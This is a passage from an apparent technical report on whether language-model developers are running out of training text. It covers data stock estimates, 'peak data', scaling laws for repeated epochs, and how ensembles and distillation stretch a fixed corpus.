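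Licences recover part of what crawlers miss, and several developers also buy printed books. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on bulk purchases of used books, describes orders of 1,000 to a million books, which workers cut apart, scan and destroy. Developers want old books partly because any book printed before 2022 is free of chatbot output. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled that training on books the company had bought and scanned was fair use, but that it had infringed copyright by downloading pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

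Books add little to the total, however. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare tokenizers, books averaged about 587,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens, so a million such books contain 0.14 trillion tokens. ISBNdb, the supplier in TMTPost's account, lists over 111 million titles. One copy of each would yield about 16 trillion tokens, before removing overlapping editions. Price is not the main obstacle, since a publisher quoted by TMTPost complains of offers of about $10 per book for a permanent training licence, or roughly $70 million per trillion tokens.

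Private text is much more plentiful. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 760 trillion tokens, and that messages in chat apps total over 1,000 trillion. The second figure may be too low, because it assumes that an average message of 5.66 words is 4.5 tokens, when their own rate of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. But they doubt that developers will use much of this text, because training on it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it, its quality is probably low, and competing companies each hold a part. Even if developers could use all of it, the forecast date would be only about a year and a half later.

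### The data term at the full stock

The table roughly estimates how far all this text could take a model under the two fits of the loss law. It gives the data term in nats per token, using the unrounded constants of the original fit and those of the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Tokens (D) | What the amount represents | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | Chinchilla's training run | 0.142 | 0.075 |
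| 33 trillion | Largest disclosed text run, 2026 | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| 100 trillion | Filtered web, without repetition | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| 300 trillion | Effective stock, with repetition | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 trillion | Upper end of Epoch AI's interval | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 3,100 trillion | Whole web, as if all of it were useful | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Going from Chinchilla's training set to the full effective stock reduces the data term by 78 percent on the original fit and 86 percent on the refit. (With β rounded to 0.28, the original fit gives data terms of 0.163 and 0.036 nats.) With an excess of 0.031 nats, the model's probability for the actual next token is about 3 percent below an ideal predictor's in the geometric average, and with 0.011 nats it is about 1 percent below. If repeating data didn't help at all, the 100 trillion row would apply instead, and the data term would be about 40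 to 50 percent larger.

These values are extrapolated far beyond the evidence, because the runs that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted used at most 500 billion tokens and 300 trillion is 600 times as many. The ratio between the two fits' data terms grows from 1.9 at Chinchilla's token count to 2.9 at the full stock. Both fits assume that the exponent stays constant over the whole range. If the data term fell more slowly after 1.4 trillion tokens, with the exponent of 0.14 predicted for Wikipedia articles, it would be 0.067 nats at 300 trillion on the original fit and 0.035 on the refit. The law also assumes that new tokens are as useful as earlier ones, which is doubtful for text that developers reach only after using the best.

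A model must also be large enough to make use of the text. Villalobos and colleagues examined the effect of model size using the refitted constants, with D fixed at 300 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 15 trillion parameters and a model-size term of about 0.013 nats, slightly more than the data term. Making the model ever larger would shrink that term toward zero, leaving only the data term. They estimate that this would improve the model as much as up to a hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Progress could continue this way for another three to six years, at a declining rate.

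### "Peak data"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known case that text is running out in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He argued that computing power keeps growing through better chips, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to a fossil fuel, an existing supply that developers are using up. He said the world had reached "peak data", so pretraining in its current form would end, and he named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation at the time of answering as possible sources of further progress.

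The argument depends only on the difference in growth rates, so it holds even if developers have not used every document. The forecast also shows this difference, with text growing by at most 10 percent a year and demand more than doubling. Besiroglu, who also worked on the forecast, made a milder version of the point in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* in 2024, saying that without more data, developers can no longer scale up their models efficiently.

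The best reply is that much data remains unused. OpenMined, which develops ways to use private data without exposing it, argues in *No, AI hasn't run out of data* that nearly all of these models have learned from the public web, which is only one source of data. The numbers support this limited point. The largest disclosed training run on text used about a third as many tokens as the filtered web contains, and the whole web holds about six times as much raw text as its indexed part. The fossil-fuel comparison is also imperfect, because training on a text does not use it up.

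But at this scale, more text would lower the loss only slightly. If developers could use all 3,100 trillion tokens of the web, and all of it were as good as the filtered part, this tenfold increase over the effective stock would lower the loss by at most 0.015 nats on either fit. By comparison, going from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the loss by 0.027 nats on the original fit.

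## What training on the same text again is worth

The forecast of an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens assumes that repetition makes a corpus worth two to five times its size. Repetition can help because each training update changes a model's parameters only slightly, so one pass leaves some of the patterns in a text unlearned. But it can also cause overfitting: the more often a model trains on the same passages, the more it fits details that do not recur in new text. The usual sign is a growing gap between the loss on the training text and the loss on new text. Another pass lowers the loss on new text only if the benefit of learning more patterns outweighs the harm from overfitting.

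### Repeated tokens at a discount

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) presented the first systematic scaling law for repeated text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a filtered web corpus. The longest runs processed 900 billion tokens, and some models trained on the same text up to 1,500 times.

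In the most direct comparison, the model size and the total number of tokens processed stayed the same, and only the share of unique tokens changed. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. On 19 language tasks, a 2.8-billion-parameter model averaged 20.9 with fresh text, 20.6 with four passes over the same text, 19.2 with 14 and 14.1 with 44.

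To turn such results into a law, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition of a token is worth a constant fraction, 1 − δ, of the one before. A corpus of U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, then has the value of U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + … + (1−δ)^R·U fresh tokens. When δ is small, this sum is close to

effective data = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))), where R* = (1−δ)/δ.

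The effective data then replaces D in the data term. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the last.

For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, four epochs (R = 3) are worth about 373 billion fresh tokens, nearly as many as the 400 billion processed. Sixteen epochs are worth about 1,060 billion, out of 1,600 billion processed. More epochs never raise the total above about 1,640 billion. Under this law, Epoch AI's factor of two to five takes between two and about five and a half epochs.

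Even the maximum gain from repeating text is modest, because the data term falls so slowly as the amount of text grows. Multiplying the effective data by 16.4, the maximum, cuts the data term by 55 percent with the exponent from the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, and by 64 percent with the exponent from the refit. Four epochs already cut it by 31 to 38 percent.

On very small corpora, combining repetition with larger models reduced loss much more. With 100 million unique tokens, the runs with the lowest loss used roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as the best single-pass run on the same text. This took about 7,000 times the compute but cut the loss by more than half, so most of what could be learned from the text was still unlearned after a single pass.

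### When more epochs raise the loss

In this law, effective data can only grow with repetition, so another epoch can never raise the predicted loss, although it can raise the actual loss. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes a model of 336 million parameters trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its loss on new text was lowest, at 4.89 nats, after about five epochs and rose to 7.61 by epoch 32.

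Muennighoff and colleagues saw rising losses too, and left most of those runs out of the fit. They reasoned that a developer can always stop training, or remove excess parameters, before the loss starts to rise. That is a fair defence of the ceiling on effective data, but it means the law can't predict when to stop. Watching the loss during training can also mislead. The developers of Galactica, a language model for science, stopped after 4.25 epochs because the loss on held-out text rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff's team saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in its own runs, but the loss soon began falling again.

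Lovelace and colleagues instead model the harm as a separate term. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, another filtered web corpus, with repeated runs of up to 16 epochs. They first fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the single-epoch runs. Then they used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were fresh, and examined how far the actual loss exceeded the prediction. The excess grew with the number of extra epochs R and the number of parameters N, and shrank with the number of unique tokens U. The simplest law that captures this is

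L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens now count in full toward the data term, but each extra epoch adds a penalty. The penalty coefficient P was 0.023 nats at the standard setting of weight decay, a technique that shrinks parameters slightly at each update.

For a model of 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, with the fitted constants, going from one epoch to eight cuts the data term from 1.41 to 0.58 nats and adds a penalty of 0.20, so the loss falls by about 0.63. Going to 16 epochs cuts the data term by only another 0.15 nats but adds 0.23 to the penalty, so the loss rises. The lowest loss is near eight epochs. For a model twice as large on the same corpus, each extra epoch adds twice the penalty, and the lowest loss is at about five epochs.

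This one-coefficient law explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs at standard weight decay, while the effective-data law explained 58 percent. A version with four fitted constants, in which the penalty grows faster than linearly with R, explained over 99 percent. Once Lovelace's team included runs of up to 64 epochs, the penalty laws also fitted the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues better than Muennighoff's own law did.

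Lovelace and colleagues also tested the laws on new runs, because a law that fits existing runs well may still be a poor guide to new ones. For a given corpus and compute budget, they found the model size and number of epochs with the lowest predicted loss under each of the three laws, then trained a model with each combination. The table gives each model's perplexity on new text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

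| Unique tokens and compute (operations) | Law of Hoffmann and colleagues | Effective-data law | Penalty law, four constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5×10^18 | 25.31 (280 million parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500 million, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 1×10^19 | 18.95 (390 million, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550 million, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700 million, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 2×10^19 | 20.44 (700 million, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950 million, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3 epochs) |

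In the last row, the penalty law's advantage is 0.09 nats over the effective-data law and 0.14 over the law that ignores repetition. The last two rows show that doubling the compute on the same 500 million tokens made the models chosen under the two older laws worse. Under both laws, most of the extra compute went into larger models, but training also ran for an epoch or two more, and together these changes more than doubled R·N/U. Under the penalty law, the model was even larger and the number of epochs fell from five to three.

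The results contradict the earlier advice of Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended spending extra compute on more epochs before more parameters. Their law discounts both repeated tokens and parameters beyond about one for every 20 unique tokens, and in their fit the excess parameters lost value faster. But they took the law's basic constants from Hoffmann's runs instead of their own, and those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation among their single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to Muennighoff's runs, the constants explained 99 percent of that variation, the discount on parameters practically vanished, and the advice reversed to larger models and fewer epochs.

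### Value against the same text, cost against fresh text

By 2026, published findings on repetition seemed to conflict. One study found that training for four epochs was nearly harmless, while another found that repeating a few documents was very harmful. Larger models tolerated repetition worse than smaller ones in some cases but not in others. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trace much of the disagreement to differences in what each study compared.

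A training run that repeats its text can be compared with two natural baselines. The first is a single epoch on the same text, which uses less compute. This comparison shows whether a developer who has no more text should keep training. The second is a single epoch on as many fresh tokens as the repeating run processes in total, which uses the same compute. This comparison shows how much worse the model is for lack of fresh text. A run can improve on the first baseline and still fall well short of the second.

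To measure both, Chai and Xiong trained five sizes of model, from 23 to 361 million parameters, on web text. They varied the training length from 5 to 300 tokens per parameter and the number of epochs from one to 16. For each size they also measured how the loss falls with fresh text. The value of a repeated token then comes directly from that curve. If a run on U unique tokens and D tokens in total reaches the same loss as a single epoch on U_eq fresh tokens, the average repeated token is worth

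η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

of a fresh one. In a second epoch, η was between 0.87 and 1.02 at every training length. After eight epochs, it was about 0.65 in the longest runs, but zero or below in the shortest. A negative value means that the repeated run ended worse than a single epoch on the same text. That happened in 21 of the 80 repeated runs for which Chai and Xiong had the matching single-epoch run, and no effective-data law can represent it.

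The excess loss from repeating text, compared with training on fresh text, depended almost entirely on one quantity, which Chai and Xiong write as z = (R−1)N/U. Their R counts all epochs, including the first, so z is the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter, the same quantity that appears in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. N here includes the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large part of very small models. The excess loss was about 0.02·z^1.07 bits per byte, which is about 0.06 nats per token when z = 1, at 4.5 bytes per token.

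Value and cost together determine how far repetition is worthwhile. Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which η falls to one half. It was close to

2.7·(D/N)^0.24,

and it hardly depended on model size as such. It came to four or five epochs for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and to about ten for runs of 300. The effective-data law has a fixed R* where these measurements show a limit that moves with the length of training. It rises because the cost of a repeat shrinks with more unique text per parameter faster than the benefit of fresh text does.

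Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 published base models and found a median of 210 tokens per parameter among ordinary (dense) models of 10 to 100 billion parameters. At 210 tokens per parameter, the formula gives a critical count of almost ten epochs over about 21 unique tokens per parameter. In the paper's own experiments with 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, the loss was still falling after four epochs at every size tested, which is consistent with a fairly high tolerance for repetition.

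### Why the published results seemed to conflict

If z determines how much repetition hurts, the effect of model size depends on how much the corpus grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same one billion tokens. Loss was lowest after 15.3 epochs at 127 million parameters, 7.9 at 252 million, 5.8 at 511 million, 4.1 at 1 billion and 3.6 at 2 billion. On a fixed corpus, larger models overfit sooner because they have less unique text per parameter.

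Larger models tolerate fewer epochs when the corpus is fixed, but this trend almost disappeared when the corpus grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter. For web text, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For program code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5.

The formula for z also puts earlier experiments on one scale. In the 8.7-billion-parameter comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, z was about 0.6, while the well-known experiments on small repeated subsets, described below, had values in the hundreds. For the first case, Chai and Xiong's curve predicts a small excess loss of about 0.01 bits per byte, roughly three times what Muennighoff's team measured. Their measured excess was 0.5 percent of a loss near 2.2 nats per token, which is about 0.011 nats per token, or 0.0035 bits per byte. The curve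 ranks the results correctly, but its constant does not transfer between training setups.

The most important result for this report's main question concerns a corpus of fixed size. Chai and Xiong used their fitted curves to find the best split of compute between parameters and epochs. Both should grow together at first, until the predicted loss reaches a minimum close to the critical epoch count. For half a billion tokens, that minimum is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and for a billion it is at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond this data-limited plateau, every way of using more compute within the range they studied raised the loss. Lovelace's runs on 500 million tokens suggest that much larger models may get past the plateau, since these runs kept improving with only about three epochs and fewer than five tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's grid did not cover that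 region.

### Repeating only part of the corpus

Developers usually repeat some parts of a corpus more than others. They repeat scarce, high-quality sources more often than ordinary web pages, as Hoffmann's team did with Wikipedia, and imperfect filtering leaves many copies of some documents in the corpus.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied this case at Anthropic in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90 percent of these were unique and 10 percent came from a small repeated subset. They varied the size of the subset, which changed the number of repeats but not the total. When an 800-million-parameter model saw a subset of 100 million tokens (0.1 percent of the total) 100 times, its loss rose to about that of a model half its size. Calculated on that subset alone, z was nearly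 800.

Repeating a larger subset fewer times, or a smaller one more times, did less damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains why the damage peaks between these extremes. A large subset repeated a few times is hard to memorise, and a tiny one takes up little of the model's capacity. The model can memorise a subset of intermediate size, but doing so takes up capacity that it would otherwise use for general patterns. The damage was worst where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

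Repeating text can also badly damage a particular ability while raising average loss only slightly. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether models could continue a paragraph that appeared several times in the context. With only 3 percent of the training tokens repeated, at the worst number of repeats, the models did as badly on this task as models a third their size, though their overall loss was only as bad as that of models about 15 percent smaller. Repetition also did disproportionate damage to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it.

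In those experiments every model had the same number of training tokens, which was too few for the larger ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the experiments with training length scaled to model size, again drawing 10 percent of tokens from a repeated pool. Harm still peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The peak came at about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool for a model with 34 million parameters, and at about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool for one with 344 million.

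The highest loss in each series of runs was 1 to 4 percent above that of a run without repetition. Because loss falls slowly with compute, even this small increase is equivalent to losing much of the compute. The 344-million-parameter model at its worst repeat count did no better than a run without repeats that used 67 percent of the compute, so the repeated text, a tenth of the training tokens, wasted a third of the compute. The exact share depends on a loss floor fitted to only six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the existence of the peak as the more reliable finding. They found the same kind of peak in a linear regression that ignores some of the relevant inputs and trains on duplicated examples, so the cause need not be specific to transformers.

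In their fitted trend, the number of repeats that does the most harm falls almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extrapolated, the trend would reach two repeats at around 30 billion parameters. But the largest model in the study was about a hundredth of that size, and the researchers warn against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. The trend also predicts only which repeat count does the most harm, not how much harm it does, so it does not imply that seeing a document twice does great harm.

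Ordinary amounts of partial repetition do much less damage. Chai and Xiong trained models at 20 tokens per parameter, with half of the tokens drawn from a repeated subset. Two passes over the subset raised loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte at any model size. Eight passes raised it by about 0.033 at 45 million parameters and 0.025 at 1.2 billion, averaged over web text and code. Repetition harmed the larger model less here, whereas in Chudnovsky's test the wasted compute grew with model size. The two results are compatible because Chai and Xiong held the number of repeats constant, while Chudnovsky's team took each model's worst case and measured the damage in compute.

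Partial repetition also makes small experiments misleading, as *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out. Developers often choose the proportions of their sources by training small models on short runs. Suppose a source of 10 billion tokens makes up 5 percent of the mix. A test run of 100 billion tokens uses half of that source once, while a full run of 10 trillion tokens with the same proportions goes through all of it 50 times. The mix that was best in the test run may therefore be a poor choice for the full run.

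### What counts as a repeat

All of these laws depend on the number of unique tokens, but a model can learn nearly the same thing from two documents that are worded differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such near-duplicates behave more like exact repeats as models improve.

Researchers altered 1,000 web documents while keeping their meaning, for example by translating them into French or Chinese. For each version, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on it would move a model's parameters. In weak models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language or capitalization. In stronger models, the gradients for a document and its translation pointed in increasingly similar directions. In a collection with K distinct meanings, the number of effectively independent documents levels off near K/ρ,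 where ρ is the share of the training signal that depends on meaning. This limit falls as ρ rises toward one, so the same corpus becomes effectively smaller.

Near-duplicates also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues found that the similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose predictably with corpus size up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million. The largest models, which are best at recognising duplicates, therefore train on the corpora that contain the most of them.

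The evidence that repeating the same meaning in different words harms training is indirect. The models Kazdan's team trained, with 34 to 344 million parameters, were too small to recognise such repetition, so the team used exact copies instead. Limiting the pool of documents hardly affected the small models but increasingly hurt the larger ones. The team calls exact copies a pessimistic stand-in, and I agree, because a translation still teaches a model something about the second language. Even so, the results give a reason to think that 100 trillion unique tokens of filtered web text would act like fewer unique tokens for a very capable model.

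How repeats are arranged also matters. Chai and Xiong presented the same tokens the same number of times in different orders. Repeating each block of text several times in a row before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole corpus once per epoch. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch made almost no difference. For the same number of repeated tokens, repeating a larger set of documents once more raised the loss slightly less than repeating a smaller set three more times.

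The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. In models of 59 million parameters, each trained on a single source, the loss on program code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum after 16 epochs, while the loss on books had not risen. The loss generally rose more for sources with more predictable tokens. Varying the form of a repeated text can reduce the harm when there are many epochs. For example, splitting the same words into different tokens each time raised the loss slightly in runs of up to four epochs, but lowered it by 0.15 bits per byte in runs of 16.

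Repetition can have different effects in later stages of training. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher at solving problems after 128 epochs on 400 examples of written-out reasoning than after one epoch on 51,200 examples. Its scores improved even while its loss on unseen examples rose.

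### From small models to the whole web

The experiments behind the penalty laws used models of at most a few billion parameters and, in most cases, a few billion unique tokens or fewer. The penalty also varies about twentyfold between training setups. Lovelace and colleagues obtained P = 0.023 nats from their own runs at standard weight decay and 0.007 at ten times that setting, though the stronger setting made single-epoch training worse. They obtained 0.0029 from the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. Chai and Xiong, who used no weight decay, found an excess equivalent to roughly 0.06.

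A rough calculation shows what this uncertainty means for the full supply of text. It assumes the 100 trillion unique tokens of the filtered web and a model of 5 trillion parameters, or 20 unique tokens per parameter. The table combines the one-coefficient penalty with the data terms of the two fits of Hoffmann's law. It gives the best number of epochs and the resulting fall in loss compared with a single epoch.

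| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0.023 | 6 epochs, 0.011 nats | 3 epochs, 0.003 nats |
| P = 0.0029 | 31 epochs, 0.022 nats | 15 epochs, 0.008 nats |

The constants come from different experiments, and the calculation extends them to a corpus more than 10,000 times larger than any in Lovelace's study. It also assumes that the penalty depends only on R and on the ratio of N to U, at any scale. If so, as model and corpus grow together, the penalty for each extra epoch would stay constant while the benefit shrank with the data term, so the best number of epochs would slowly fall. Chai and Xiong saw hardly any such decline for web text up to 1.2 billion parameters, and a slight one for code.

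Better training methods can considerably increase the number of useful epochs. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens. With a typical batch size (the number of passages processed in each update), loss was lowest after 8 epochs. With a smaller batch, which makes the updates noisier and so discourages memorisation, it was lowest after 20. The best number of epochs rose to 32 when Min also joined the documents into new training sequences in every epoch and applied weight decay to the parameters that represent the vocabulary. For a 153-million-parameter model, the same changes raised the best number from 40 epochs to 112 and then to 240. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with the same number of tokens, models of 1 to 2 billion parameters did best after only about four epochs.

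For the larger model, these changes lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.95 nats on the same text. Much of the harm that earlier studies attributed to repetition therefore came from methods designed for a single pass. But small batches require many sequential updates, which extra processors do little to speed up. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach the near-optimal stopping point.

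## How far unlimited compute can take a fixed corpus

Epoch limits alone do not show how low the loss on a given corpus can go, because a developer with enough compute could abandon training methods designed for a single pass. Kim and colleagues tried to find out by training on 200 million tokens of filtered web text, with no limit on compute, and looking for the method that gave the lowest loss on new text.

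### Larger models with stronger weight decay

They began with the standard method, which is to repeat the text, enlarge the model and keep weight decay at its usual value of 0.1. They tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) separately for each model size. Even so, making the model about ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

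Stronger weight decay removed this obstacle. At each update, the optimiser adjusts every parameter to predict the training text better, and also shrinks it by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. A parameter therefore stays large only if the adjustments keep enlarging it. Patterns found throughout the corpus cause such adjustments more often than the details of one passage, which may be why weight decay limits memorisation. At a learning rate of 0.001, the customary weight decay of 0.1 shrinks each parameter by 0.01 percent per update. The two largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, which shrinks each parameter by 0.32 percent at the same learning rate.

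Once Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The results for four sizes fit the curve

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. The estimated data-limited plateau of this method is therefore 3.43. The extrapolation is short, because the curve puts the largest model only 0.035 nats above the plateau, and estimates from three random seeds differed by at most 0.02. But the result depends on careful tuning. When the researchers used the weight decay that suited the smallest model at every size, larger models no longer improved steadily.

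### Ensembles and distillation

Another way to use compute is to train several models separately and average their predictions, which makes an *ensemble*. Each member trains on the same text, but with different random initial parameters and a different passage order. Kim and colleagues averaged the members' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities for each token and rescaling the means to sum to one.

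An ensemble of this kind never has a higher loss than its members have on average. If K members give token x the probabilities p₁(x) to p_K(x), the ensemble's surprise at the token that appears is

average surprise of the members + ln Z, where Z = sum over x of (p₁(x)·…·p_K(x))^(1/K).

Z is one if all members assign the same probabilities and less than one otherwise, so ln Z is zero or negative. Suppose one model gives "yes" 90 percent and "no" 10 percent, while another gives each word 50 percent. The geometric means are 0.671 and 0.224, and their sum, Z, is 0.894. Dividing each mean by Z gives the ensemble's probabilities, 75 percent for "yes" and 25 percent for "no". Since ln Z is -0.11, the ensemble's surprise is 0.11 nats below the two models' average, whichever word comes next.

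For ensembles of K 300-million-parameter models, the loss in excess of the plateau shrank roughly as 1/K. The estimated plateau was 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43, the plateau for a single model of any size. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay made it overfit more and perform worse alone, but lowered the ensemble's plateau to 3.27. Letting the members also grow without limit lowered the estimate to 3.17.

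A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li may explain why ensembles do so well. It holds that when several features of a text each point to the right answer, a single network tends to learn one of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. In an early experiment by Kim's team, ten models trained jointly as one system improved on a single model by only 0.02 nats, which fits the theory.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces that compute by training one model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained a new model of the same size on nine batches of generated text for every batch of real text. The student processed 33 billion tokens, about 160 times the size of the corpus. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for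 the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained directly, so it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's gain.

A single teacher can also improve a student of its own size. A deliberately overfitted teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 when half of the student's training text was real. With generated text alone, the student's loss was 4.07, so the real text kept self-distillation from degrading the model. All the information in the generated text about how people write came from the same 200 million tokens. Those tokens therefore supported much better predictions than the standard method obtained.

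The methods also helped when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. Part of the gain came from simpler changes, smaller batches and repeated text, which raised a single model's average on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

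### A lower plateau with the same slope

Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They compared the methods by data efficiency, the factor by which the standard method's corpus would have to grow to match a better method's plateau. The table gives the results for 200 million tokens. The last column uses a floor of 1.92, the middle of their estimated range.

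| Method | Estimated plateau | Data efficiency | Reducible loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, best setting | 3.75 | 1 | – |
| Tuned weight decay, model size without limit | 3.43 | 2.29 | 17% |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, members without limit | 3.27 | not given | 26% |
| Ensemble, members and their size without limit | 3.17 | 5.17 | 32% |

They then fitted a power law in corpus size to the best losses of the standard method, the tuned single models and the ensembles of ever larger models. All three fits gave nearly the same constants, with data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and floors of 1.89 to 1.96. If the exponents and floors really are equal, a better method is worth the same multiple k of text at every corpus size, and its reducible loss is

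B/(kD)^β = k^(−β) · B/D^β.

With k = 5.17 and β = 0.235, the factor k^(−β) is 0.68, so unlimited compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, whether the corpus holds 200 million tokens or 200 trillion. The rest still shrinks slowly as the corpus grows. Doubling the corpus removes about 15 percent of the reducible loss under any of the three methods.

A method would need a data efficiency of about 19 to halve the reducible loss by better training alone, and about 18,000 to cut it to a tenth. On the fitted curves, the standard method reaches a loss of about 3.04 with 1.6 billion tokens. That is lower than the 3.17 estimated for these methods with unlimited compute and 200 million tokens, one-eighth as much text.

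The matching exponents are also evidence about why models learn slowly from text. Liu and Gore attribute the small exponent to training time, which grows with the corpus in a single pass. Training time was not the limit in these experiments, because the researchers chose the number of epochs that gave the best result. The best losses still fell slowly as the corpus grew, so too few training steps cannot be the whole explanation, and the text itself probably accounts for much of the slow decline.

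### Fits to fits

The estimate of 5.17 rests on several extrapolations. For each of the four corpora and four model sizes, Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five members and extrapolated the loss to infinitely many members. They then extrapolated the 16 resulting values to infinitely large members, which gave one plateau per corpus. Finally, they fitted the data law to the four plateaus, but four points are a weak test of a law with three constants. The efficiency at 200 million tokens depends less on extrapolation, since an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method, and the best single model was 2.09 times as efficient.

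The common floor is much less certain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, refitted the results that Kim's team obtained for single models with tuned weight decay. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a floor of 2.66 and a data exponent of 0.46. It also fitted poorly, because it implies that extra text lowers the loss of small and large models equally. In the new runs by Xu and colleagues, extra text helped large models more. They proposed a formula in which the shortages of parameters and text interact:

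loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss switches from being limited by model size to being limited by text. For an infinitely large model, the data exponent is α/(1+α), the same relation as in Hutter's model of rare patterns. On the runs from Kim's team, this formula had about a fifth of the error. It gave a loss floor of 2.44 and a data exponent of 0.37.

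A formula can predict losses well and still leave the loss floor undetermined. Xu and colleagues fitted their formula to their own runs on 100 to 300 million tokens, and it predicted the losses for 400 million tokens to within 0.01 nats. But the fitted floor was practically zero, and it rose to 0.31 when they added the 400-million-token runs to the fit.

The share of reducible loss that compute removes depends on the floor. At 200 million tokens, compute lowers the loss by an estimated 0.58 nats, whatever the floor is. That is 32 percent of the reducible loss if the floor is 1.92, 44 percent if it is 2.44 and 53 percent if it is 2.66. With a floor as low as 0.31, it would be only 17 percent.

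The whole filtered web is about 60,000 times larger than the largest corpus in these experiments, so any estimate for it is a long extrapolation. With a floor of 1.92 and an exponent of 0.235, the standard method would have about 0.084 nats of reducible loss at 100 trillion tokens, and unlimited compute would cut this to about 0.057. The three fitted floors differ by as much as 0.07 nats, more than twice this gain. If the two methods' exponents differed by just 0.01 in either direction, unlimited compute could remove anywhere from 22 to 40 percent of the reducible loss at that scale. The experiments therefore support a gain of about a third only for small corpora, and nobody has tested whether it persists for larger ones.

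### Learning to fill in masked text

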